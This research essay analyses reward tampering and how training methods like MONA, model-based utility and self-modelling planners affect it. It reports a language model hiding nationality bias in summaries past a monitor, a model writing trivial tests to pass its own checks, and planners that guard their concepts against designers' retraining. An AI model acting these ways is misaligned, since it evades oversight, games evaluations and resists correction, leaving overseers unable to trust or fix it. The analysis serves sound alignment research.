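Tampering with a sensor often takes time and pays off later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that leaves this later payoff out of the agent's objective. MONA stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". At each step, training favours the action a that maximises

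rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. The agent can learn long plans, but only where the overseer can see in advance that each step is useful.

In the diagram for an ordinary reinforcement learner, all later rewards are utility nodes for the current action, while in MONA's diagram the only utility nodes are the current reward and the current approval. The action still affects later states and rewards, but no path leads from them to a utility node, so by the graphical test the agent has no instrumental control incentive on them. The diagram still admits an incentive on the current state, reward and approval, so the agent may have a reason to mislead the overseer about its current action.

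MONA is therefore a remedy for what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, which requires at least two steps. It would not stop an agent from using Ring and Orseau's delusion box, which can falsify the reward in the same step that the agent programs the box. Designers have to choose steps small enough that an overseer can judge each one and no single step can do unacceptable harm.

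### The Camera Dropbox test

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in a 4 × 4 gridworld called Camera Dropbox. The agent has to push one of two boxes into a hole in the bottom left corner. A camera pointed along the bottom row ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can put both boxes in the hole.

Each box earns an observed reward of 1, and each step subtracts 0.01. Since an episode lasts at most 50 steps, the extra moves subtract less than 0.50, so the second box always increases the total observed reward. The designers' intended reward for the second box is −1. The agent chooses its moves from the layout of the grid, not from the camera, so it can still navigate when the camera is blocked.

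The researchers computed a policy that does the task as intended and used the value of each position under that policy as the approval. They then varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. An agent that optimised one step at a time, as MONA requires, did not learn to block the camera. Agents that looked further ahead were more likely to block it, even though they received the same approval. Good approval is therefore not enough to prevent tampering if the agent can still gain from later rewards.

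With random noise added to the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, agents performed well without blocking at some horizon. Without any approval, agents needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all.

The researchers also trained neural networks in the same environment with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from their released data and the best result from Heath's own experiments with learned approval.

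| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA, approval from the ideal policy | MONA, learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the camera and scores twice | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Does the task as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | about 1 million | about 1 million | 1,536 |

Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from a network that always blocked the camera, and the network unlearned the behaviour. This is good evidence that MONA changes what training rewards, because the result can't be explained by the agent failing to discover that it could block the camera.

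The ideal policy gave the overseer a perfect solution to the task, which designers of a real system would not have. Heath replaced it with two simple classifiers trained on examples of behaviour. One estimates the probability that an action is part of intended behaviour, the other estimates the probability that it is part of hacking, and the difference between them serves as approval. The agent never hacked, but it rarely completed the task. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. His training runs were hundreds of times shorter than the original ones, and he ran most configurations only once. His experiments therefore leave open whether MONA works with learned approval.

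### Approval that depends on outcomes

The overseer must not base approval on what happened after the action, because doing so brings the later payoff back into the objective. Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated the problem using a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, that processed invented loan applications in two steps. It first summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the summary. A second model monitored the summaries and penalised references to nationality.

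The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a match and −1 otherwise, a model that ignores nationality can average at most

0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded this limit, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants, who were marked for rejection in the data, than for Welsh applicants. With MONA, the model scored about 0.4, and changing the stated nationality made little difference to its decisions.

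The researchers then based each summary's approval on the decision a frozen copy of a model made after reading it. As in decoupled approval, the agent cannot coordinate with its own later behaviour. But the agent learned to influence the frozen model through the summary's tone, and nationality again affected the decisions.

### The cost in performance

An agent trained with MONA will usually get less observed reward than one trained to maximise the total, but it can do better work where the reward is easy to exploit. In another experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write trivial tests. Asked to sort a list, for example, it tested the same already-sorted list ten times and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model got a lower observed reward but did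 better on separate, high-quality tests.

Requiring an overseer's approval can keep an agent from using a good strategy that the overseer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37" in a 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and only later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer with the same understanding of Go as those experts would probably not have approved it.

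A MONA agent can still do better than its overseer. If approval reflects how well an expert would do after each action, the agent does at least as well as the expert, because it chooses the best action at each step instead of copying the expert's choice. If approval reflects optimal play, the agent is optimal too. Both results assume perfect optimization, and performance is measured by the given reward, so they don't guarantee good behaviour where that reward is wrong.

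MONA also does not guarantee in general that an agent won't learn multi-step hacking. A short-sighted agent may block a camera by accident, while doing something that looked useful for another reason, and then exploit the blocked view. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training that actively searches for such strategies. They thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring first. But they advised against using a monitor's verdicts as a reward in ordinary reinforcement learning unless developers can tolerate an agent that learns to hide its reasoning from the monitor.

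## Evaluators made from the agent's own concepts

When an agent tapes a picture of a diamond to its camera lens, the camera shows a diamond, but the agent still believes that the goal area is empty because it knows about the picture. If the evaluator scores this belief instead of the camera image, the picture does not raise the score. Hibbard proposed such an evaluator in *Model-based Utility Functions*. The agent first learns a model of its environment from its observations and actions, and the evaluator then computes the score from variables in that model.

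In one of Hibbard's examples, the agent observes a variable in its environment that is either true or false. The variable keeps its value for four steps, then takes a new one at random. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the next value. It can predict the value on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, so it averages

¾ × 1 + ¼ × ½ = 0.875.

The agent can also overwrite its own observation with anything, as in Ring and Orseau's delusion box. But if it keeps doing so, it loses track of the variable and its average falls to 0.5, so it leaves the observation alone. Hibbard notes that this protection depends on the agent needing to observe its environment. In a fully predictable environment, an agent with an accurate model gains nothing from further observation.

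Designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they can't name one of the model's variables. Hibbard suggests that they supply a specification, such as a description or a set of images, and a program that matches it to some structure in the learned model. For example, a utility function that equals 1 when John Smith is healthy needs one match for John Smith and another for his health. The program may find no match, or several. After a successful match, the utility function refers to a variable in the agent's model, but that variable may not correspond to anything in the environment.

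In his later note on wireheading, Hibbard accepts that the method needs an accurate model, but he argues that an agent without one will fail in simpler ways first. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This reply addresses agents whose models are wrong by accident, but not agents that gain by making their models wrong.

### Belief states and the predictive model

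Everitt and colleagues add the predictive model to the causal influence diagram as a node, Θₜᴾᴹ, which can change over time. The model gives probabilities for future observations, and it summarises the past in a belief state, Bₜ. A belief state can be a list of probabilities for the possible states of the world, or the internal state of a neural network. The reward is

Rₜ = R(Bₜ; Θᴿ),

so observations affect it only through the agent's beliefs.

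Two predictive models can encode the same belief differently. Suppose the world is in state 1 or state 2. One model represents 90% confidence in state 1 as (0.9, 0.1), while another reverses the order and represents it as (0.1, 0.9). If the reward is the first number, the same confidence gives a reward of 0.9 under one model and 0.1 under the other. An agent that switched models would start working towards state 2, although nothing in the world had changed. Tampering could cause the switch, but so could ordinary further training.

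A change of predictive model can therefore change the agent's aims, just as a change of reward function can. For a considering agent, which allows for the effect of such changes on its later choices, the diagram contains the path

A₁ → Θ₂ᴾᴹ → A₂ → B₃ → R₃,

where B₃ is the belief that the present model would form at step 3. Everitt and colleagues conclude in Claim 8 that this agent may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model. According to Claim 9, an ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence the model. Both claims assume that the implemented reward function stays fixed and that the predictive model is private, affecting the world only through the agent's actions. For Claim 9, the agent must also plan as if its later choices will not use the later model as evidence about the world.

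The solution to observation tampering in Claim 9 works only if the reward function interprets belief states correctly. If it misinterprets some of them, the agent can gain by entering one of those states. Everitt and colleagues think correct interpretation is possible, at least in principle, because an agent with no reason to alter its model leaves the relation between the world and its beliefs stable.

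The beliefs must also contain the relevant facts. Training a model to predict observations won't push it to represent the diamonds unless they will affect something the agent might see. In the gridworld with fake diamonds, the real positions help to predict what the agent will see, because its first observations are genuine and it can clear the fakes later. Designers can encourage the agent to look by withholding reward until its belief clearly shows that the task is done.

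### Ontological crises

An agent that preserves its predictive model stops learning, which designers rarely want. Everitt and colleagues point out that a considering agent can instead protect its objective by ensuring that any update to the model comes with a matching update to the reward function. In the example with two states, the matching reward function would return the second number instead of the first. The agent's 90% confidence in state 1 would then yield a reward of 0.9 under either model.

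Suppose a considering agent expects to collect 3 diamonds with its present model. A faster model could let it collect 4, but the new model lists its beliefs in the opposite order, so with the old reward function the agent would collect rocks and no diamonds. It therefore prefers its present model (3 diamonds) to the new model alone (0), and prefers the new model with a translated reward function (4) to both. To compare these options, the agent must consider changes to its reward function as well as to its model.

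The translation may be hard to find. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) uses "ontology" for the model in which an agent describes its environment. An agent faces an ontological crisis when it adopts a new ontology in which its old goal may have no clear meaning. For example, designers might tell an agent that knows only classical physics to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model that does not include atoms, it needs a new way to evaluate the room.

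De Blanc's solution is a map φ from states of the new ontology to states of the old one. The map can be uncertain, so φ(s′ | s) is the probability that the new state s corresponds to the old state s′. The translated utility is

U_new(s) = Σ φ(s′ | s) · U_old(s′),

summed over the old states s′.

To find φ, de Blanc also looks for a second map, from the old ontology to the new one. The two maps should let each model simulate the other. For example, one can predict an action's effect in the new model by translating the starting state into the old model, applying the action there and translating the result back. A program adjusts both maps until these indirect predictions are as close as possible to the direct ones, in both directions, and the two models agree about what the agent will sense.

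De Blanc tried this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent thinks the corridor has four cells, then discovers it has five. It can sense only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end with its counterpart and divided the new middle cell about equally between the two old interior cells. The translated utility was 1 at the right-hand end and 0 elsewhere, as desired.

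De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite set of states, and it becomes too slow for large ones. It also relies entirely on the structure of the two models, so it couldn't tell apart two states that behaved identically and looked the same to the agent.

An agent can still have reason to refuse a new model even if the translation is perfect. Suppose its present model gives a 90% chance that a diamond lies to the left, while a new model, trained on more data, gives a 90% chance that it lies to the right. A considering agent judges the switch by its present model, which predicts that an agent using the new model will dig on the right and find the diamond only 10% of the time. It will therefore refuse the new model unless its present model already represents the new one as better informed.

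Hibbard recognises that an agent cannot assess a better predictive model by looking ahead with its existing one. In his framework, the agent learns its model by looking back over its history, and it does not choose this updating as an action. Everitt and colleagues' diagrams allow actions to influence the predictive model, so the agent can have a reason to preserve it.

### Four things to distinguish

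The published analysis treats the predictive model as a whole. The rest of this analysis, up to the discussion of Demski's work, applies the path criterion anew to one concept inside the model. Suppose a planner's world model contains a concept of "diamond" whose activation designers can read out as a score. Four variables are easy to confuse:

- N₂ is the number of diamonds in the goal area after the planner's move.
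- Θ₂ᶜ stands for the parameters of the diamond concept after the move. They determine how the concept responds to any input.
- Z₂ is the activation of that later concept on the real camera image.
- Ẑ₁ is the activation of the present concept on the outcomes that the planner imagines before it moves, with one value for each possible move.

Suppose the planner can dig up a diamond, tape pictures of five diamonds to its lens, or retrain its concept on mislabelled images until the concept scores everything 10. The concept can score either an image or a layout of the grid.

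| | Dig | Tape pictures | Retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamonds in the goal area | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Concept parameters afterwards | unchanged | unchanged | always give 10 |
| Activation on the real image | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Present concept's activation on the imagined image | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Present concept's activation on the imagined layout | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A planner that maximises its concept's later activation on the real image retrains the concept. If the planner instead applies its present concept to imagined images, it tapes pictures to its lens, because the unchanged concept gives those images a high score. If it applies its present concept to imagined layouts of the world, it digs. Holding the concept fixed removes the gain from retraining but not the gain from false images. To remove both, the planner must also score what it expects the world to contain instead of the images it expects to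 see.

### A goal about diamonds and a goal about activation

With a single move A₁, both goals share these arrows:

- A₁ → N₂ → O₂ → Z₂, where O₂ is the camera image. Digging changes the diamonds, the diamonds change the image, and the image changes the activation.
- A₁ → O₂, because the planner can tape pictures to the lens.
- Θ₁ᶜ → Θ₂ᶜ → Z₂ and A₁ → Θ₂ᶜ, because the later concept develops from the present one and the planner can retrain it.
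- Θ₁ᶜ → Ẑ₁, and an information link from Ẑ₁ to A₁, because the planner consults its imagined outcomes before it moves.

The diagrams differ only in the arrow into the utility node U, which comes from N₂ if the goal is about diamonds and from Z₂ if it is about activation.

| Variable | Path from A₁ to U if the goal is diamonds | Path from A₁ to U if the goal is activation |
|---|---|---|
| Diamonds, N₂ | A₁ → N₂ → U | A₁ → N₂ → O₂ → Z₂ → U |
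| Camera image, O₂ | none | A₁ → O₂ → Z₂ → U |
| Later concept parameters, Θ₂ᶜ | none | A₁ → Θ₂ᶜ → Z₂ → U |
| Activation on the real image, Z₂ | none | the same paths |
| Present concept parameters, Θ₁ᶜ | none | none |
| Imagined activation, Ẑ₁ | none | none |

By the path criterion, a single-move planner whose goal is about diamonds has no instrumental control incentive on its camera, concept or activation. If the goal is about activation, the diagram admits an incentive on all three and on the diamonds, although the planner ignores the diamonds in the example with retraining.

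The imagined activation has no path under either goal because it helps cause the move rather than resulting from it. A planner with a goal about diamonds may calculate its score by applying its present concept to each imagined layout. This does not make its goal about activation, because making a move cannot raise that move's imagined score.

With a second move A₂, a planner whose goal is diamonds can have a reason to influence its later concept, because that concept helps it choose:

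A₁ → Θ₂ᶜ → Ẑ₂ → A₂ → N₃ → U.

Unlike an ignoring planner, a considering planner takes this path into account. This extends Claims 8 and 9 and needs the same kind of assumptions, including that the concept is private.

### When a planner gains by altering its concept

The path does not determine whether a considering planner will preserve, improve or corrupt its concept. Suppose the planner must deliver one of two stones on its second move. Exactly one is a diamond, and the planner's current concept identifies it 80% of the time. On its first move, the planner can leave the concept alone, make it always give 10, or recalibrate it. Recalibration corrects three quarters of the concept's errors and introduces none, which raises its accuracy to 95%. If the concept always gives 10, the planner will choose a stone at random.

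| What the planner maximises | Leave alone | Recalibrate | Always give 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamonds delivered | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| The present concept's verdict on the stone delivered | 1 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| The later concept's activation on the stone delivered | 1 | 1 | 10 |

The planner that maximises diamonds recalibrates its concept if its model includes the possibility that the concept misclassifies a stone, perhaps because a jeweller has checked its past choices. The planner that maximises its present concept's output refuses, because the recalibrated concept will choose a different stone 15% of the time, and each of those choices scores as a failure under the present concept. The planner that maximises the concept's later activation corrupts the concept.

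An ignoring planner with either of the first two objectives is indifferent between the three moves.

Freezing the planner's concept of a diamond also preserves the concept's mistakes. Designers who want the planner to improve its concept must give it a goal that refers to diamonds themselves. They have to convey that goal through examples, feedback or some description, which the planner could interpret differently than they intended.

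### Demski on stable pointers

Abram Demski considers how an agent could acquire such a goal in *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018). He separates an "easy" problem of wireheading from a "hard" one. The easy problem is that a standard agent gains by altering its reward system, and current-reward-function optimization solves it. Demski likens the difference between the two designs to the difference between using a word and mentioning it. A current-reward-function agent uses its utility function to judge the world, while a standard agent treats the function's output as a part of the world to control.

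The problem is hard when designers cannot write down the utility function and have to define it through something else, such as how much a person likes a plan. The agent can then often manipulate whatever they chose.

Demski considers a system that learns from labelled examples how to build bridges. If designers train a classifier on the system's observations, the system can satisfy it by playing a video of bridge-building in front of the camera. The designers can add examples of this trick labelled as failures, but they cannot foresee every trick, especially if the system keeps learning while the classifier stays the same.

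In Demski's second approach, model-utility learning, the system learns a model of the world purely by trying to predict well. To represent the goal, a separate classifier learns which states of that model count as building a bridge. The system should then reject a new trick because it involves no bridge. The approach also offers a way to handle an ontological crisis. When the model changes, designers retrain the classifier on the original examples, so they don't need de Blanc's map between the old and new models.

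But the classifier may learn the wrong concept. People labelled the examples, so it could learn "a situation that people recorded and labelled as bridge-building for this system" instead of "building a bridge". This unintended concept always fits the labels at least as well as the intended one. If the labellers made 20 mistakes in 1,000 examples, a perfect concept of bridge-building would disagree with 20 labels, and the unintended concept would disagree with none. More negative examples cannot help, because the unintended concept would match their labels too.

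In a causal influence diagram of a planner with this interpretation, the arrow into its utility comes from the labelling process instead of the bridge. If the planner's actions can affect the labelling, the diagram admits an incentive to control it. A commenter on Demski's post adds that sensor data is a physical event too, so a classifier that reads a model of the physical world could still learn a goal about the sensor. The same applies to activation if the planner's model includes its own internals. Reading the score from the world model therefore makes a goal about the world possible but doesn't guarantee it.

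In Demski's third approach, people evaluate the interpretations directly. The system might ask them to classify invented examples, including bridges in imaginary worlds where nobody labels anything. Only the intended concept includes those bridges. However, the system would have to explain its learned model in terms that people understand, which Demski regards as a large problem of its own.

### Wentworth's pointers problem

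A classifier can pick out the right variable in an agent's model without establishing what that variable refers to. John Wentworth takes up this problem in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), where he treats a person as an ideal agent that maximises expected utility. In his model, utility depends mostly on latent variables, which the person infers rather than observes directly, such as trees, cars or other people's happiness.

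People care about the actual values of these variables, not their own estimates. Someone may hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is living happily, even if they will never find out. Wentworth argues that an AI system should therefore aim at the variables themselves. But some latent variables may correspond to nothing in the world. If a person values the happiness of ghosts and there are no ghosts, it is unclear what satisfying that value would mean outside the person's model.

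Suppose an AI system learns what someone wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. The person ranks a world lower if they see mass graves in the news, but misses killings that the pictures don't show. The system may infer that the person objects only to reported killings. It has learned what affects the person's estimate of how good a world is, and optimising that estimate can mean concealing the killings.

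Asking the person to rank the system's proposed actions instead does not solve the problem. The person may be unable to predict the results, or may lack the concepts to describe them, just as premodern people could not have described genetic engineering. Observing the person's behaviour isn't enough, because behaviour depends only on the person's estimates. It also doesn't show how much the person values the happiness of people their choices never affect.

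Wentworth concludes that the system may predict badly if it adopts the person's world model, but that a better model may not contain the variables the person's values depend on. The pointers problem is to find which things in the world, or in another model, correspond to those variables, and to say what "correspond" means. A page on the forum LessWrong, *the pointers problem*, gives the example of a chair, where a solution would be a function from the chair in an agent's model to the chair in the world.

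Wentworth thinks the problem is solvable for at least some concepts. Trees, for instance, form a pattern that recurs across the Earth, and examining one tree helps to predict others. An alien or an AI system with a very different world model could therefore recognise the same pattern. Diamonds seem similarly favourable, but many things people value are much less clearly defined.

A review published with Wentworth's post notes that his question closely resembles de Blanc's. De Blanc considers one agent that changes its model, while Wentworth considers a translation from a person's model to an AI system's. The reviewer proposes defining utility on a simple, fixed model that leaves many details open. Each more detailed hypothesis the agent can consider comes with a map back to the simple model, and the agent uses that map to find the utility of any state. The formula has the same form as de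 Blanc's, but the agent has its maps from the start and does not have to find one when its model changes. The proposal still assumes that whatever the simple model specifies about the world is correct, so it doesn't help when someone values something that doesn't exist, such as the happiness of ghosts.

### Whether ordinary training is enough

In an online discussion with Demski, one critic objected that none of this requires a special framework and that the worry about wireheading rests on a misunderstanding of reinforcement learning. The critic argued that reward strengthens whatever thinking led to the rewarded action, and that the trained agent need not want reward. If designers reward an agent at the right moments, it can come to care about diamonds themselves. The critic was confident that skilful training on human feedback can instil good values in this way.

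Demski agreed that reinforcement learning does not, by definition, produce agents that seek control of their reward. He was concerned that training cannot penalise an agent for having the wrong goal if that goal leads to the same rewarded behaviour. An agent that accurately models the source of its rewards and aims at that source will do at least as well in training as an equally competent agent that aims at diamonds.

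The critic replied that timing matters. If an agent learns to value diamonds before it knows anything about its training, it may already be earning its rewards by the time it could form a goal about reward. Training would then do little to reinforce the new goal. Demski disagreed, though with low confidence. He suspected that in large neural networks the possible goals are all present from the start, so the order of the evidence matters little. He thought this was more likely to be true of language models than of reinforcement learning.

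They disagree about which diagram describes a trained planner, and the path criterion cannot settle this because it takes the planner's utility as given. If the critic is right, ordinary training can produce a planner whose utility depends on diamonds and which has no reason to inflate the activation of its diamond concept. But if that planner considers how changes to the concept will affect its later choices, it may still have a reason to resist retraining. It would then matter a great deal whether the concept it learned early was the one its designers intended.

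## Planners with and without a model of their own internals

A planner can have a reason to resist having its diamond concept retrained only if its world model has variables for that concept or for the later choices that depend on it. These variables make up its self-model, which a planner may lack. A designer's diagram can therefore show that tampering would benefit the planner even when the planner's own model doesn't include tampering.

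### Two diagrams of the same problem

The diagrams in the reward tampering paper show the actual causal structure of the environment. Everitt and colleagues regard the instrumental goals they find there as real means to reward, which matter mainly for systems capable enough to use them. They do not specify how capable a system has to be. Using such a means may take advanced causal reasoning, but they point out that competence at a task often develops before an understanding of it.

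Suppose a panel on the wall resets the planner's diamond concept so that it gives 10 to everything. The designer's diagram then contains a path from the planner's move through the concept to the concept's output. If the planner maximises that output and its own diagram contains the same path, it can plan to press the panel. If its diagram lacks the path, it cannot plan to raise the output this way, though it may still press the panel by accident or learn to press it by trial and error. The planner's diagram can also contain a path that the designer's diagram lacks. If the planner wrongly believes that a second panel resets its concept, it may spend its time pressing that panel.

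The designer's diagram is the right one for working out what training could reinforce, and the planner's is the right one for predicting what the planner will do deliberately.

### Embedded agency

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain why the two diagrams differ by comparing two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen and acts only through the controller, and he can hold the whole game in his mind. Nothing in the game can change Alexei, so he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same kind of parts, and can change those parts.

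Most theories of rational agency describe agents like Alexei, which Demski and Garrabrant call dualistic. Their main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could produce, weights each one by 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length of its program in bits, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer program can carry out AIXI's calculation, so none of the environments it considers can contain AIXI, and no amount of observation will give it an exact model of itself.

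A real planner is in Emmy's position. The computer that stores its diamond concept is in the same world as the diamonds, and the designer's diagram can include both. The planner's own diagram must omit much of the world, possibly including the planner itself, because a model that fits inside the planner cannot describe the whole world in detail.

Adding a self-model brings difficulties of its own. One is that an agent that knows what it will do may be unable to work out what would happen if it did something else. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and knows its own program. The program searches for a proof of what each choice would yield. It takes the $5 if it proves that this yields more, and otherwise it takes the $10. Given enough time to search, it takes the $5:

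1. Let P be the statement "taking the $5 yields $5, and taking the $10 yields $0".
2. If P had a proof, the agent would find it and take the $5. The first half of P would then be true. The second half would be true as well, because in logic any statement of the form "if the agent takes the $10, then …" is true when the agent does not take the $10.
3. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the agent can prove this. By Löb's theorem, whenever one can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true, the statement has a proof.
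4. The agent finds the proof of P and takes the $5.

Causal influence diagrams avoid this by treating the present decision as set from outside, whatever the planner's policy is. "Full" self-modelling here means only that a considering planner predicts its later choices and treats them as events in the world. It does not predict its present choice.

Everitt and colleagues describe another limit in their 2016 paper on self-modification. If each action includes the choice of a new policy, and a policy prescribes an action after every possible history of such actions, then the number of policies would have to exceed itself, which is impossible. They avoid this by letting the agent choose only among policies that have names, such as computer programs, and they accept that some policies have no name.

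### What the planner maximises and what it models

The effect of a self-model depends on the planner's objective. In the table below, the concept scores the contents of the goal area, not camera images, so the planner gains nothing from falsifying its observations. "Inflating the concept" means changing it so that it gives higher scores.

| What the planner models | If it maximises the present concept's score of the predicted world | If it maximises the concept's future output |
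|---|---|---|
| Nothing of itself | no reason to inflate or preserve | no reason to inflate or preserve, if it predicts the output by a fixed rule |
| Itself, but not its changed later choices | no reason to inflate or preserve | reason to inflate |
| Itself fully | reason to preserve | reason to inflate, then to preserve the inflated concept |

A planner that has no self-model and whose objective is its present concept's score has no path through that concept, provided its model also lacks any stand-in for the concept. Suppose people can inspect the concept and bring the planner diamonds when they like what they find. The planner could learn that a certain keystroke leads to diamonds. It could then press the key and change its concept without knowing it has one. The privacy assumption therefore matters here too, even though the planner knows nothing about it.

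The ignoring planner (second row) needs the concept to be private and its scores to be state-based, as in Claim 3. If the concept is also uninformative about how the world changes (Claim 2), the considering planner (third row) has no reason to influence it except to preserve it. The 2016 paper calls these three assumptions together "modification independence".

When the planner maximises the concept's future output, ignoring changes to its own later choices no longer helps, because the path from the move through the concept to the output does not pass through those choices. The 2016 theorem on hedonistic agents covers this case. Everitt and colleagues prove it for an agent that ignores changes to its later policy, and note that an equivalent result holds for an agent that takes them into account.

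That theorem assumes the agent loses nothing by tampering. A real planner has a reason to inflate its concept only if it would gain more than it loses. The theorem also covers only changes that the agent makes to itself. If people can restore the original concept, a planner that models itself fully has a further reason to stop them.

A planner that maximises the output but has no self-model must still represent the output to aim at it. If it predicts the output by applying a fixed copy of the concept to the predicted world, it has no reason to touch the concept. But if it learns to predict the output directly from its moves, it can discover that pressing the panel leads to a 10. Its diagram then has a path from the panel to the output but still has no node for the concept.

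### Work or guard

Suppose a planner has two moves, and its concept counts diamonds. On the first move it can do one of three things:

- Work. This yields 1 diamond but leaves the concept open to a retraining, after which it will count rubies.
- Guard. This yields nothing and blocks the retraining.
- Inflate. This yields nothing and makes the concept give 10 whatever the goal area contains.

On the second move, the planner makes 3 of whatever the concept then counts. If the concept assigns 10 to everything, the planner makes 3 diamonds or 3 rubies with equal probability. The score depends on what the goal area contains at the end.

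| What it maximises | What it models | Predicted score: work | Predicted score: guard | Predicted score: inflate | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present concept's score | nothing of itself | 4 | 3 | 3 | work |
| Present concept's score | itself, but not its changed later choices | 4 | 3 | 3 | work |
| Present concept's score | itself fully | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | guard |
| Concept's future output | nothing of itself | 4 | 3 | 3 | work |
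| Concept's future output | itself, but not its changed later choices | 3 | 3 | 10 | inflate |
| Concept's future output | itself fully | 3 | 3 | 10 | inflate |

When the objective is the present concept's score, the planner that fully models itself chooses to guard, because it predicts 3 diamonds from guarding and only 1 from working. The other two planners with this objective expect 4 diamonds from working, so they work and end up with 1 diamond and 3 rubies.

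In the fifth row, the planner knows that after it works, its concept will count rubies. It plans as if all its later choices will serve its present aim of a high output, so it expects to make 3 rubies and score 3.

As in the digging example, the designers will welcome the guarding if the retraining is an accident, but not if it is their own correction.

The considering planner does not need to be sure about the retraining. Let p be the probability it gives to working changing its later choices. Working then yields an expected

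1 + 3(1 − p) = 4 − 3p

diamonds, so the planner guards once p exceeds 1/3. The threshold for inflating can be lower still. Suppose the planner in the fourth row begins to suspect, with probability q, that the inflating move really works, and otherwise keeps its old model. Inflating then has an expected score of

10q + 3(1 − q) = 3 + 7q,

which exceeds the 4 it expects from working once q is greater than 1/7.

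The first two planners in the table make the same choice for different reasons. The planner with no self-model lacks information that more experience can supply. The ignoring planner already has that information, but its objective gives it no weight. If both observe many episodes in which rubies follow work, the first may start to guard, but the second still has no reason to.

Learning algorithms differ in a similar way. SARSA and Q-learning both estimate the value of each action from experience, and neither needs a variable for the concept. SARSA's estimate for an action depends on the next action the agent actually takes, while Q-learning's depends on the best next action available. Suppose a fixed diamond counter supplies the rewards in the example. After working, the agent makes rubies, so SARSA learns a value of 1 for working and 3 for guarding. Q-learning instead uses the value of making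 diamonds next, provided the agent has sometimes tried this after working, so it learns 4 for working and 3 for guarding. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some variants of SARSA may be naturally considering and Q-learning naturally ignoring.

### Planners that judge changes to themselves

Some researchers expect future agents to learn a value function, which rates the courses of action the agent imagines. In an online exchange with Demski, one researcher described the reward function of such an agent as an outside editor of the value function. When the agent does something that the reward function identifies as bad, the reward function changes the value function so that it rates similar actions lower.

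An agent of this kind does not automatically have a reason to seize control of its reward, because it chooses actions by its present value function rather than by the reward it expects. It will seek such control only if its value function has come to rate that highly. The researcher compared this with people, only some of whom are hedonists. Once the agent's world model includes the agent itself, it can imagine the outcome "the editor will stop me caring about diamonds", which a value function that favours diamonds will rate low. The editor then corresponds to the retraining in the work-or-guard example, and the researcher accepted that the agent may have an incentive to subvert it. Demski found the account reasonable but, as in the discussion of ordinary training, saw no easy way to rule out the wrong goals.

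The forum essay *Optimization happens inside the mind, not in the world* applies similar reasoning to planners that search through a learned world model. Such a planner may predict that an action would bring it a very strong reward. It may also predict that training would then reinforce the action until the planner did nothing else, and that continued reinforcement would eventually erase everything it had learned. If the planner currently values other things, it will reject the action as a mistake.

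This argument assumes that the planner values something besides the signal. A planner that maximised its concept's future output could make the same prediction and still take the action if the output stayed high.

The essay also argues that a planner may refuse to repair an error in its own world model. Suppose designers train a false belief into the model, that any forbidden act, such as deceiving people, ends in disaster. The planner has enough data about itself to know that the belief is false, and it considers an operation that would remove the belief and is not itself forbidden. But the planner predicts that it would sometimes commit forbidden acts after the operation, and it evaluates that future with its current model, in which those acts end in disaster.

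To put numbers on this, suppose the planner collects 3 diamonds if it leaves its model alone. After the repair it would collect 8, with a 10% chance of a forbidden act along the way. If the present model scores the disaster at −100, the repair has an expected score of

0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−100) = −2.8,

so the planner keeps its false belief. The author states that this is not a proposal for making AI systems safe. As a safeguard it would be fragile, since it depends on the planner knowing that the belief is false and continuing to plan by it. The example belongs with the considering planner that preserves its predictive model, and it shows that such a planner can protect a known mistake.

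### Hibbard's self-modelling agents

A designer may also want a planner to model itself so that it can maintain and improve its hardware. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, starts from his earlier proof that an agent that makes only strict improvements will not choose to modify itself. The proof also assumes that the environment can affect the agent only through its observations and that the agent has all the computing power it needs. Neither assumption holds for an agent inside the world, which can compute only approximations and would benefit from better ones.

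An agent that plans in the ordinary way, by looking ahead, cannot tell how much an upgrade to itself would help. It would have to work out what it would do with more computing power than it has. It could do that only slowly, and the environment would change in the meantime. This kind of planning also cannot represent how much worse the agent would do if it were damaged.

Hibbard's solution is for the agent to learn from its own record. At time t, it looks back at each earlier step i and computes how well things have gone since:

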